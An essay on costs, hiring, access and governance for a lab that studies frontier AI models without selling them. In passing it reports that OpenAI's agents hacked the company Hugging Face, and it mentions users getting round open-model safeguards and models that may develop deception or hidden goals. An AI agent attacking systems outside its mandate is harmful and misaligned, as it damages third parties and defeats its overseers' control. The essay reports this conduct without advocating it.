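Fortune (2026) is the source for the stake and the missing end date, and The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* is the source for the 2024 figure. Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, sets out the plan in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. Its four areas are life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. The AI resilience work has three starting points, which are "AI model safety", biosecurity and the effects of AI on children. If the Foundation split the $1 billion evenly between the four areas, and the resilience money evenly between its three parts, model safety would get about $83 million, just over a quarter of the smallest reference budget.

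A study-only lab might do better asking for money as a medical project. The Foundation's Alzheimer's programme wants to map how the disease develops and find signs of it for use in clinics and trials, and Goodfire found a possible sign by inspecting a model of human DNA. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) reports that more than $125 million has already gone to health datasets. It argues that nobody has enough incentive to pay for some data of great public value, and the same argument applies to inspecting scientific models. But the argument is strongest for cheap, specialised models, so this kind of funding would probably not cover a frontier one.

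The $25 billion commitment could in principle cover the middle budget for more than eight years. The Foundation would have to sell a lot of shares first, and it has promised most of the money to other things.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

In January 2026, before Anthropic's share offering, Amodei wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He said employees had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match.

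How much this is worth depends on how much of the company the founders own. Suppose, for illustration, that they hold a tenth of it between them. At the $1.75 trillion valuation after the first day of trading, the pledge would be:

*$1.75 trillion × 10% × 80% = $140 billion*

At a 5% payout, this would provide $7 billion a year. If the shares lost half their value, it would still provide $3.5 billion a year, enough for the middle budget. Neither amount would come close to covering the largest budget.

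A pledge like this may take years to reach researchers. The founders have to transfer the shares to a charity, which they may do over many years. Insiders usually can't sell for some months after a company lists, so the charity may have to wait for cash. Then someone has to decide on a grant. Donors in the United States often put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend grants later, with no legal deadline for paying out the money.

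The staff's giving is further along. Anthropic recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations in the third quarter of 2026, so employees have probably already donated shares on a similar scale. It's unclear how much will go to AI safety, since employees can choose other causes, such as global health.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the coming wave of donations at $40 billion a year and tied it to two companies' share listings. Anthropic's has since gone ahead. If all of that money arrived, it could pay for even the largest reference budget, with $10 billion left for everyone else. Coefficient Giving, which is preparing for the same wave, says it is unclear how much will arrive or when. Its own giving is the better guide for now. It expects to commit about $1 billion to AI safety this year, a fortieth of Stan's estimate.

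### Paying for restraint with AI shares

A lab funded by this money would depend on other companies selling access to frontier models, which it had promised not to do itself. Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation are rich because customers pay to use Claude and ChatGPT, and their shares gain value when the companies release better models and sell more. A study-only lab might find evidence that such models are too dangerous to release. If people took the finding seriously, the donors' shares would lose value.

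Even in good faith, a lab that hopes for another grant may word a warning more gently or look into a different problem first. The OpenAI Foundation has especially close links to OpenAI, because its board controls the company and its head of AI resilience, Wojciech Zaremba, is one of the company's co-founders. Money from elsewhere makes it easier to do investigations that might embarrass an AI company. For example, Redwood's chief scientist helped to investigate after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Redwood's main support for the next two years comes from Coefficient Giving.

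If governments slowed the release of new models, which some of these donors say they want, AI shares would probably fall, and donations would fall with them. The link between share prices and donations could be useful if donors sold their shares while prices were rising, since they would have the most to give when AI was advancing fastest and the need for safety work was greatest. But a lab that still held shares during a crash, or after a successful campaign for restraint, would lose its income just when it might be able to catch up with the leaders.

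The obvious remedy is for donors to sell their shares and give the lab cash at the start, with no right to take it back. They would then have less to lose from the lab's findings. Funding the larger projects this way would take time, since a $60 billion share sale would be about three-quarters the size of Anthropic's record offering. It seems practical for the $5.6 billion project, which the founders' pledges could pay for 25 times over if they are worth about $140 billion.

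## Could it hire the researchers it needs?

Even with its full budget secured, a study-only lab would have to persuade researchers to leave companies that pay them largely in shares. On the middle budget, it could probably match what those companies pay a typical employee, but not what they offer top researchers. On the smallest budget, it would need people willing to take a large pay cut.

### What the leading labs pay

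Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives an average of $106,920 a month per employee, or about $1.28 million a year. That average covers all employees, including sales and support staff, so researchers probably cost more. The $1.7 billion can't include the $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

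OpenAI's stock compensation alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a staff of about 4,000, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures reported by Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the total at 46.2% of the company's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% for 18 technology companies before they went public. The typical OpenAI employee may have received much less than $1.5 million, because a few very large grants can raise the average considerably.

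The best-known pay figures come from Meta, which set out in 2025 to staff a new superintelligence lab. In July there were reports that it had offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million. 虎嗅网 gives differing accounts of these offers. Sam Altman said publicly that Meta was making offers to researchers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the offers were real and thought them cheap next to the value such people create. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left in September 2026 after only a year. Packages that size normally pay out over several years, so the researcher probably gave up most of the money.

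These offers are a poor guide to what a study-only lab would have to pay, but the reasoning behind them is useful. 虎嗅网 argues that companies bid according to what they would lose if a competitor hired the person. Headhunters told Chinese reporters that one excellent researcher can save an eight-figure sum on compute by improving how a model trains.

The second argument depends on how much a lab spends on compute. A researcher who makes training and experiments 1% cheaper would save $17 million a year on the middle budget, which allots $1.7 billion to them. At Anthropic, which was spending about $27 billion a year on research compute by late 2026, the same researcher would save $270 million a year. So a leading lab can sensibly offer about sixteen times as much for the same person, even before counting the cost of losing them to a rival.

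### Why shares are hard to replace

A growing company can pay its staff in new shares without spending much cash, though this slightly dilutes the existing owners. OpenAI's stock grants in 2025 came to about $6 billion, or 0.7% of the company at the $830 billion valuation that Fortune reports. Investors barely notice that much dilution, but a lab with no shares would have to find $6 billion in cash to match the grants.

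Shares can also grow in value far faster than a salary. Anthropic was worth around $60 billion in early 2025 and about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. Shares worth $500,000 in early 2025 would have been worth about $14.6 million by then, or about $11 million if later fundraising had diluted the stake by a quarter.

Staff at an unlisted company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges for outside investors to buy them. In a sale of this kind in October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares. 虎嗅网 warns staff not to count on the value of their shares until an outsider has paid for them. For example, if a big company hires away a start-up's leaders instead of buying the start-up, the remaining employees' options may be worthless.

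This gives a lab that pays in cash a small opening. A cautious person might prefer $1 million in the bank to $1.5 million in shares they may never be able to sell. The opening shrank when Anthropic went public, because its staff will be able to sell their shares on any trading day once the usual restrictions on insiders end.

A study-only lab has no share price, but it could offer researchers shares in another company. OpenAI did this when it was a non-profit. In a February 2016 email, now public through the Musk lawsuit, Greg Brockman described the founding researchers' pay as $275,000 a year plus 0.25% of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran. New recruits got $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, which they could take in shares of Y Combinator or of Musk's company SpaceX.

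A donor who had made a fortune from Anthropic or OpenAI could pay a study-only lab's staff in the same way. But the researchers would then have the same conflict of interest as the donor.

### What other employers pay

Public institutes pay far less. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, or $86,000 to $193,000. Even the top of that range is about 15% of Anthropic's average cost per employee. The institute has still hired people who could have earned much more elsewhere, but it doesn't train frontier models, so it doesn't need many of the specialists the leading labs compete for.

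Brockman's email gives a rare view of a non-profit bidding against rich companies for those specialists. One candidate, Ian Goodfellow, was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares a year at Google. He said money wasn't his main concern, and he joined. Another, Andrew Tulloch, was earning about $800,000 a year at Facebook. He worried about the pay cut and stayed there for several more years.

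OpenAI's offers were low at first, but they rose. Its tax filings for 2016 show that it paid Goodfellow more than $800,000, although he only arrived in March, and Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million. Sutskever later said he had turned down offers of several times as much. So the mission mattered to both of them, but a non-profit with famous founders and an exciting goal still had to pay its best people close to $1 million or more. Goodfellow went back to Google in 2017.

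### The bill for 200 researchers

The cash cost of matching the leading labs is simple to work out:

*yearly cost = 200 × yearly value of the package*

The table uses four pay packages. The first is the top of the UK institute's range, and the second is Anthropic's average. The third adds an assumed $500,000 in salary and benefits to OpenAI's average share grant. The fourth spreads a $100 million offer over four years.

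| Package per person | 200 researchers | Share of $0.3 billion | Share of $3 billion | Share of $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $193,000 | $39 million | 13% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| $1.28 million | $256 million | 85% | 9% | 0.9% |
| $2 million | $400 million | 133% | 13% | 1.3% |
| $25 million | $5 billion | 17 times the budget | 167% | 17% |

The middle budget includes $700 million for staff. The lab could pay 200 researchers $2 million each and have $300 million left for everyone else, which is comfortable. It could also hire a few star researchers at $25 million each, but each would cost as much as about twelve of the others.

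The smallest budget has $70 million for staff, which comes to $350,000 each for 200 researchers, 73% less than Anthropic's average. It could instead hire about 55 people at Anthropic's average, but they would have to include the people who train the model, keep it secure and run the office.

### Do scientists accept less pay for more freedom?

The best-known evidence that scientists accept lower salaries for more freedom in their research comes from the economist Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Comparing salaries across scientists doesn't settle the question, because the most able people tend to get both more money and more freedom. Stern instead compared different offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists finishing their first postdoctoral post at a leading university or medical centre, and collected 164 job offers made to 66 people who each had more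 than one.

Stern then looked at whether each employer let its researchers publish, encouraged them to, and allowed them to continue their existing projects. Across different people, these freedoms went with slightly higher pay, although the link could have been due to chance. When he compared offers made to the same person, those with these freedoms paid less. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture notes on the study, puts the discount at about 20%. The discount was similar when Stern left out university jobs. Employers who offered good colleagues and a choice of projects also paid less.

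Stern's model explains why the result could have gone the other way:

*change in pay = ability × (researcher's share of the productivity gain − value the researcher puts on doing science)*

A company that lets its staff publish may get better research from them, and they can bargain for part of the gain as higher pay. But people who enjoy doing science will accept lower pay for a job that lets them do it. Stern's data suggest that the second effect was larger for these biologists.

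A 20% discount would help a study-only lab, but not nearly enough on the smallest budget. It would cut Anthropic's average from $1.28 million to about $1 million, so the $70 million would pay for 68 people instead of 55. The study was also small, and Stern measured basic salaries in biology, where a young scientist wasn't giving up shares that might grow twentyfold.

Later surveys make the discount look less dependable. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering how much extra pay they would want in exchange for giving up publishing. Some would refuse almost any amount, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. People who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing, and they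 also wanted higher salaries when they could publish. So a lab that offers freedom in place of money may attract keen people but still have to pay the ablest ones more.

In *The Price of Silence*, an earlier survey of 1,400 young life scientists, Sauermann and Roach concluded that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. A study-only lab would have an advantage in recruiting because it has no product to protect and could publish most of what it learned. It would lose part of that advantage whenever it judged a finding too dangerous to release.

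Whether researchers stay also depends on why they value publishing. Those who want to add to human knowledge may be content for years on lower pay, but those who publish to build a reputation will later want higher pay or leave to get it. A study-only lab could easily become a place where young researchers spend two years examining a frontier model, publish a well-known paper and then join Anthropic.

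Giving researchers freedom also has a drawback for the employer. Williams describes a 2008 model by the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, in which a drug worth $10 billion needs ten stages of research to succeed. If each stage has a 50% chance of success, the project is worth about $10 million before the first stage and $5 billion before the last. Early on, it makes sense to let scientists choose their own work, because they accept lower wages in return. Near the end, wages are small compared with the value of finishing, so the employer should tell people what to do.

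A study-only lab does early-stage work, so on this reasoning it should offer researchers freedom and pay them less. But some of the work of studying its one very expensive model will be dull, and researchers who choose their own projects may all pick the same few interesting parts.

### Mission, compute and who stays

A safety mission might produce a larger pay discount than Stern found, since people who fear a catastrophe may care more about preventing it than about publishing. But Anthropic recruits the same people. Someone who wants to make AI safe can work there for $1.28 million and reasonably believe it is the best way to help. The study-only lab would have a clear advantage only with researchers who think selling frontier models does harm, and they are a smaller group.

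Wealth earned at the leading labs could make it easier for a study-only lab to hire. A researcher who has already sold $10 million of shares can afford to work for $350,000. Fortune expected an OpenAI listing to make thousands of its employees multimillionaires, and Anthropic's listing has presumably done the same for some of its employees. Nobody has counted how many of them would leave for a lower-paid job, but the study-only lab would need only a few dozen.

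Pay alone doesn't keep people. 虎嗅网 reports that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, despite one of the most expensive recruiting campaigns in history. But money and a larger company can still attract people, as when Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025.

The same article gives a median tenure of only 0.8 years for Anthropic's researchers, which probably reflects fast hiring more than rapid turnover. The research staff grew by about 150%. If that growth took a year, with steady hiring and no departures, the median researcher would have been there for about 0.83 years.

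Ali Farhadi left the donor-funded Allen Institute for AI to work on frontier-scale AI. His reason is encouraging for a study-only lab on the middle budget, because the lab would have a lot of compute. With $2 billion of compute and 350 to 700 staff, it would spend between $2.9 million and $5.7 million on compute per person. Anthropic's research compute in late 2026 came to about $5 million per employee, but its researchers each have more than that because many of its employees don't do research. Still, a researcher at the study-only lab could run experiments that no university could pay for.

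In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) found that PhD students who prefer industry care more about salary and access to resources than those who want an academic career. A lab that trained models only to study them could compete for these students on resources but would struggle on salary. Students who prefer academia might be easier to recruit, because the lab could offer them academic freedom with far more computing than they are used to.

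### Could AI do part of the work?

If AI can do research, a lab may need fewer researchers. Some of the work is already impossible without AI. If a person can label one of a model's features in a minute, labelling the 30 million features that Anthropic found in one model would take 250 years of full-time work. If the model has a billion features, labelling them all would take 200 researchers about 42 years.

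So far, though, AI doesn't seem to have reduced the demand for good researchers. Even Anthropic, which in Mowshowitz's reading is betting on AI that improves AI, expanded its research staff by 150%. It was growing in every other way too, so perhaps it would have hired even more people without AI. But a study-only lab shouldn't expect pay for the best researchers to fall soon.

The lab would also have to decide which AI to use. Its own frontier model might be the most capable assistant, but using it to plan experiments or write code would break the lab's promise to train such models only to study them. Labelling features is the only task that might still count as study.

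Paying for another company's model wouldn't break the promise, which covers only the lab's own models. But it would add to the sales that some staff joined the lab to avoid supporting, and it would send details of sensitive findings to a company that might use them. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, avoids both problems because the lab can run it on its own chips. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leaders, so their help would be slightly worse. A lab that worries mainly about models stronger than today's could accept that, and could also keep the assistant well away from the model being studied.

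If researchers cost $2 million a year each, an AI assistant that let 100 of them do the work of 200 would save the lab $200 million a year, or about 7% of the middle budget, minus the cost of running the assistant. On the smallest budget, where the lab has $70 million for everyone, the same help would let it pay 100 researchers $700,000 each instead of 200 researchers $350,000 each.

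## Could it study models that other people trained?

A study-only lab could skip training. Several companies let anyone download models with a trillion or more parameters, and a lab of about 50 people could inspect one for roughly $38 million a year, an eighth of the smallest reference budget. Its models would be some months behind the leading ones, and it wouldn't know much about how their developers made them. It would also lose part of the original reason for having such a lab, because a model that anyone can download is already in use.

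### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, whose parameters aren't public, by an average of four months. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests, and the gap in scores is about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5.

The leading open models are mostly Chinese. The Chinese company Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the first closed model on public sale to reach Kimi's score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was the best American open model and was 177 days behind. The Paris company Mistral published its trillion-parameter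 Large 4 in late October and called it the best open-weight model for coding, but it scored below both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo in tests that Amazon (2026) published a few weeks later.

The lag is longer for some skills than for others. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag from the length of the tasks models can finish. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models look at photos of half-built furniture and reason about the assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both measured hacking ability.

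| Skill | Open models behind by |
|---|---|
| Finishing long tasks (Mozilla) | about 4.4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking, the earlier GLM-5.2 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |

These figures could be a little too high. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score has often been lucky, and that a closed model is more likely to get the lucky result because testers usually run more closed models than open ones. But the figures leave out models that companies haven't released, and Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, so the gap between the models it has and those the public can download may well be growing.

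Test scores may also be a poor guide to what a model knows, which is what a microscope lab cares about. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. On Epoch AI's index, the open model Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5, but by rough estimates GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computing to train. Some of that extra computing probably went into knowledge that the tests don't measure.

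Something similar may be true in science, judging by Amazon's results. On one coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9% to 71.3%. On a test of scientific computing work, Opus 5.5 scored 61.2%, Kimi 35.7%, Ergo 21.3% and Large 4 3.1%. Carrying out scientific tasks isn't the same as having scientific knowledge, but science is the field where a microscope lab would most hope to find something new.

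### What it costs to read one

Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for taking a model apart. Researchers break it into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Goodfire, the interpretability company that examined the Alzheimer's model, has done a first version of this on a downloaded model with a trillion parameters, and published enough detail to estimate the cost.

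The model was Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. It is too big for one chip, so Goodfire spread each copy across eight. The researchers ran 3 billion tokens of text through ten copies, about half as much text as English Wikipedia, and recorded the activity at one layer. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, this took six hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the cost was:

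*10 copies × 8 chips × 6 hours × $2 ≈ $960*

Even if the chips cost three times as much to rent, the bill would be under $3,000. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took about 4.2 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $9 million if the chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed. This reading therefore cost roughly a ten-thousandth as much as the final training run. Most of the difficulty was engineering. Goodfire had to modify the software that serves the model to users, because a simpler method would have taken nearly a week on the same chips.

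Goodfire then trained a second network on the recordings to sort them into features. The researchers could change the reasoning Kimi wrote out by turning some of the features up or down while it was working. This is one way to test whether they had understood a feature.

A thorough reading would cost far more than $960. The recordings for one layer filled 33 terabytes, so recording 60 layers would fill about 2,000. The features also need labels. Suppose an AI model reads 5,000 tokens of examples for each feature and writes 100 tokens in reply. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens that Ergo reads and $3 per million that it writes, according to TrustList's *Ergo*. Labelling 30 million features would cost about $160,000, and labelling a billion about $5.3 million. Checking the labels would raise the cost, perhaps several times over.

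The table's first column is a guess at what a small lab would need each year to do this work properly. The second is the smallest reference budget minus the cost of its training runs and experiments.

| | Small reading lab | Smallest reference budget without training |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for study | $9 million (500 chips all year) | $30 million (about 1,700 chips) |
| Staff | $25 million (50 people at $500,000) | $70 million |
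| Overhead | $4 million | $30 million |
| Total | $38 million | $130 million |

The small lab would cost about 1% of the middle budget and 0.1% of the largest. Its chips could hold about 60 copies of Kimi K2 Thinking at once. Newer models need more memory (Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz), but even a third as many copies would be enough for 50 people to work with.

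Donors already give sums like this. LawZero raised about $35 million in its first few months, and Redwood Research will get about that much a year from Coefficient Giving.

### A company that lives by studying other people's models

Goodfire's founders had this approach in mind from the start. Two of them came from a recruiting start-up. The third, Tom McGrath, had researched interpretability at DeepMind and worked on the AlphaZero chess study. In an early interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath said that people often ask what interpretability is good for, and that starting a company seemed the best way to find out.

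Investors first put $7 million into Goodfire. Within a year of its founding, investors including Anthropic added $50 million, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 investors added another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The $207 million total would cover only eight months of the smallest reference budget, but it would fund the small reading lab for more than five years.

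Goodfire has published the sorting networks it trained for two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and other researchers can use them for free. Google DeepMind has published a similar set, Gemma Scope, for its own open Gemma models. A new lab could start from features that someone else had already paid to extract, but only for models much smaller than Kimi.

Goodfire's partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre. Besides the Alzheimer's work, Goodfire reports that it halved the rate at which one language model made things up by using interpretability to guide further training.

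That second result shows why investors value the company at over a billion dollars. Goodfire sells a platform for shaping models and monitoring them in use. It says it is putting more effort into training, and it has invited a few organisations to work with it on "custom, interpretable, frontier models". Goodfire is good evidence that a company can learn useful things from models it didn't train, and that people will pay for the skill. It is weaker evidence that investors would fund a lab that only studied models, because customers mostly want the skill so they can deploy their own models.

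A study-only lab could sell inspections to such customers without strictly breaking its promise, because the customers would own the models. But its income would then depend on how many models other companies deployed.

### Getting inside a closed model

To study the strongest models, an outside lab needs their developers to give it special access. Ordinary customers can see a closed model's answers but not its internal activity.

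METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got the deepest published access to Anthropic of any outsider in 2026. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the company's own use of AI. METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. The work took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. Even at Anthropic's average cost per employee, that comes to less than $700,000.

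METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR kept the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material.

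This arrangement did let METR disagree publicly with its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

METR was mostly studying how fast the company was moving. A lab that only studies models would need access to more sensitive material, either the model's parameters or recordings of its internal activity. A company could reduce the risk of theft by keeping the parameters on its own computers and letting visiting researchers run approved experiments there. But the company would still decide who could visit, for how long, and what they could say afterwards, which would give it control over the lab's only output,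 its findings.

### What outsiders can't see

A lab can study an open-weight model without asking permission, but it gets a finished model with little record of how the developer made it. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data.

The training data matter most for deciding whether a discovery is new. Suppose researchers find that a downloaded model links a gene to a disease. The model may have inferred the link from thousands of scattered facts, or learned it from one obscure paper. Only a search of the training data could settle that with any confidence. The data also help researchers catch false discoveries, such as a pattern that comes from how a hospital stored its samples. Ai2 publishes the data for its Olmo models, and Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that did the same for a national model, but neither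 gives researchers a model comparable to the strongest open ones.

Developers also save copies of a model during training but rarely publish them. The chess researchers used such copies of AlphaZero both to find new concepts and to test whether those concepts could be taught, so a lab with only the final model would need another method. Safety researchers need the copies to see when a bad habit such as deception first appears and what the developer was training the model to do at the time. Comparing successive releases of Kimi is a poor substitute because they are months apart and differ in many ways.

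Researchers need control over training to find out why a model turned out as it did, because they have to change one thing and train again. Lack of control is also a problem for the microscope plan, which starts with a model that only predicts. The strongest open models have had a lot of later training in carrying out tasks. Amazon describes Ergo as built for agent work, and Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, between Large 4's preview and its release. Some developers, including Ai2, also publish the model as it was before this stage, which is closer to what the plan calls for.

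Even the smallest reference budget could cover buying back that control, at least for a model behind the frontier. Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $11.5 million, though chips of that generation probably cost more. If experiments and everything else bring research compute to between four and ten times the final run, as they did at the three companies in Denain and Wu's study, the lab would pay $46 million to $115 million. A lab could also train much smaller models to answer questions about training, and keep the large downloaded model for questions about knowledge.

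Missing the newest abilities matters more for some research questions than for others. A lab that wants to warn people that models can now do something dangerous would be months late, and by then anyone could download a model that does it. A lab studying how models store information about chemistry could probably learn as much from last year's model.

Even with this lag, a lab that downloaded the best open model once a year would spend less than a lab that trained its own every third year on the middle budget, and would usually have the more up-to-date model. The downloaded model would start each year about 4 months behind the leaders and end it about 16 months behind, for an average of 10. The model trained in-house would be 18 months behind on average, even if it matched the leaders on the first day.

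However, the lab could only study models that developers chose to release. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to work on safety, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to be the first to run short of money. Mozilla's chief technology officer writes that Washington recently debated a ban on open models and decided against one. If developers stopped releasing models, the lab could keep the copies it had, but they would become outdated as fast as models it had trained itself.

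### If the model is already out

A lab that studied a downloaded model couldn't stop it from acting, because thousands of other people may be running the same parameters. So the safety argument for a study-only lab, that a model that never acts can't do harm, wouldn't apply. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that users can easily get round the safeguards of open-weight models because nobody controls access. If the lab found that the model had a hidden and dangerous goal, it could warn the users, but nobody could recall the copies.

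Relying on published models poses a further difficulty for anyone who worries mainly about models stronger than today's. A careful developer wouldn't publish the parameters of a dangerous model, so the lab couldn't study it, and although a careless developer might publish them, the lab would then get the model at the same time as everyone else. To study a dangerous model instead of releasing it, somebody has to train it and withhold it, or the lab has to persuade a company that already has it to give it access.

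A lab that studies models other people trained can still deliver the other half of the microscope plan, the knowledge inside the models. Whatever an open model has learned about proteins is in its parameters, whether or not people also use it to write code, and so far very few people have looked.

Supporters of a lab that only studies other people's models can also argue that it does little to speed up the AI race. A lab that trains frontier models buys tens of thousands of chips and hires people skilled at making models stronger. It also adds one more powerful model to the world, which a thief could steal or a later management could sell. The lab that only studies models would rent 500 chips, an eighth of what Mistral used for Large 4, and own no model that others couldn't get for free. It could run on donations and would never have to promise investors a return.

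This is a good reply, except that research into how models work can help developers build better ones, as Goodfire's move towards training suggests. A lab that published all its findings would be helping every developer. But a lab that trained its own models would have the same problem, and would spend at least $46 million more a year.

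## What would keep it from selling access later?

Unlike a lab that downloads its models, a lab that trains its own could start selling access as soon as training ends, and the better the model, the more money the lab would give up by keeping a promise not to sell it. Founders can make that promise sincerely and still leave, run short of cash or change their minds, so funders would want a stronger guarantee than their word. Ilya Sutskever, for example, has partly changed his mind about staying out of the market until he has built superintelligence.

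### What the promise costs

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $68 billion a year and spending about $27 billion a year on research compute, or about $2.50 in sales for each dollar of research compute. Suppose a study-only lab's model would earn sales at the same ratio, and running it for customers would cost 40% of those sales.

| Yearly budget | Compute in the budget | Sales turned down | Left after serving customers |
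|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| $3 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| $30 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion | $30 billion |

On these assumptions, a lab of any size could cover its whole bill by breaking its promise not to sell access. The exact match is a coincidence, and the sums leave out the cost of a sales team. The figures in the first two rows are probably too high, because customers mostly want the best model. A lab well behind the frontier might find few buyers, which would make its promise easy to keep, but a lab at the frontier would be turning down sales equal to about three-quarters of Anthropic's.

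People at the lab might be tempted more by the value of its shares than by its sales. After its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 26 times its yearly sales. At that multiple, a lab with $5 billion of yearly sales would be worth about $130 billion. If it became an ordinary company and gave a tenth of its shares to 500 staff, each would hold $26 million. Even at a tenth of that multiple, each would hold $2.6 million, so the promise not to sell access has to withstand pressure from employees as well as managers.

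### The board that fired Sam Altman

Few companies have had a stronger legal tie to a purpose than OpenAI had under its 2019 structure, which gave the non-profit's directors complete control of the company that took investors' money. The directors chose their own successors and seem to have owed investors nothing. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) quote the warning sent to every investor, which advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

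On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The reasons are still in dispute. Fried and Reiter think worries about how fast he was releasing products played at least some part. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, points to an independent review that attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns.

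Microsoft, which owned 49% of the company, had a few minutes' notice of Altman's removal. It pressed for his return, then offered jobs to him, Greg Brockman and their colleagues. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die, and one of them replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. By 20 November, 700 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, also signed. Altman returned the next day, and all but one of the original directors left.

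OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman, and no court overruled it, but the staff and the main investor could leave it running a company with no employees. Staff at a study-only lab would have less reason to revolt because they would hold no shares whose price depended on the outcome. They could still threaten to leave if they wanted the lab to start selling access to its models.

### What the attorneys general got in 2025

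When OpenAI restructured again in October 2025, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee non-profits in those states. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the new structure protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mostly handing out grants.

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it. Under a memorandum with California, the Foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

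OpenAI's experience is decent evidence that non-profit law can bind a lab. Fried and Reiter write that OpenAI tried to curb its directors' power in 2025 and found it difficult because it had started as a non-profit supervised by two states. An ordinary company could have done it with its owners' agreement.

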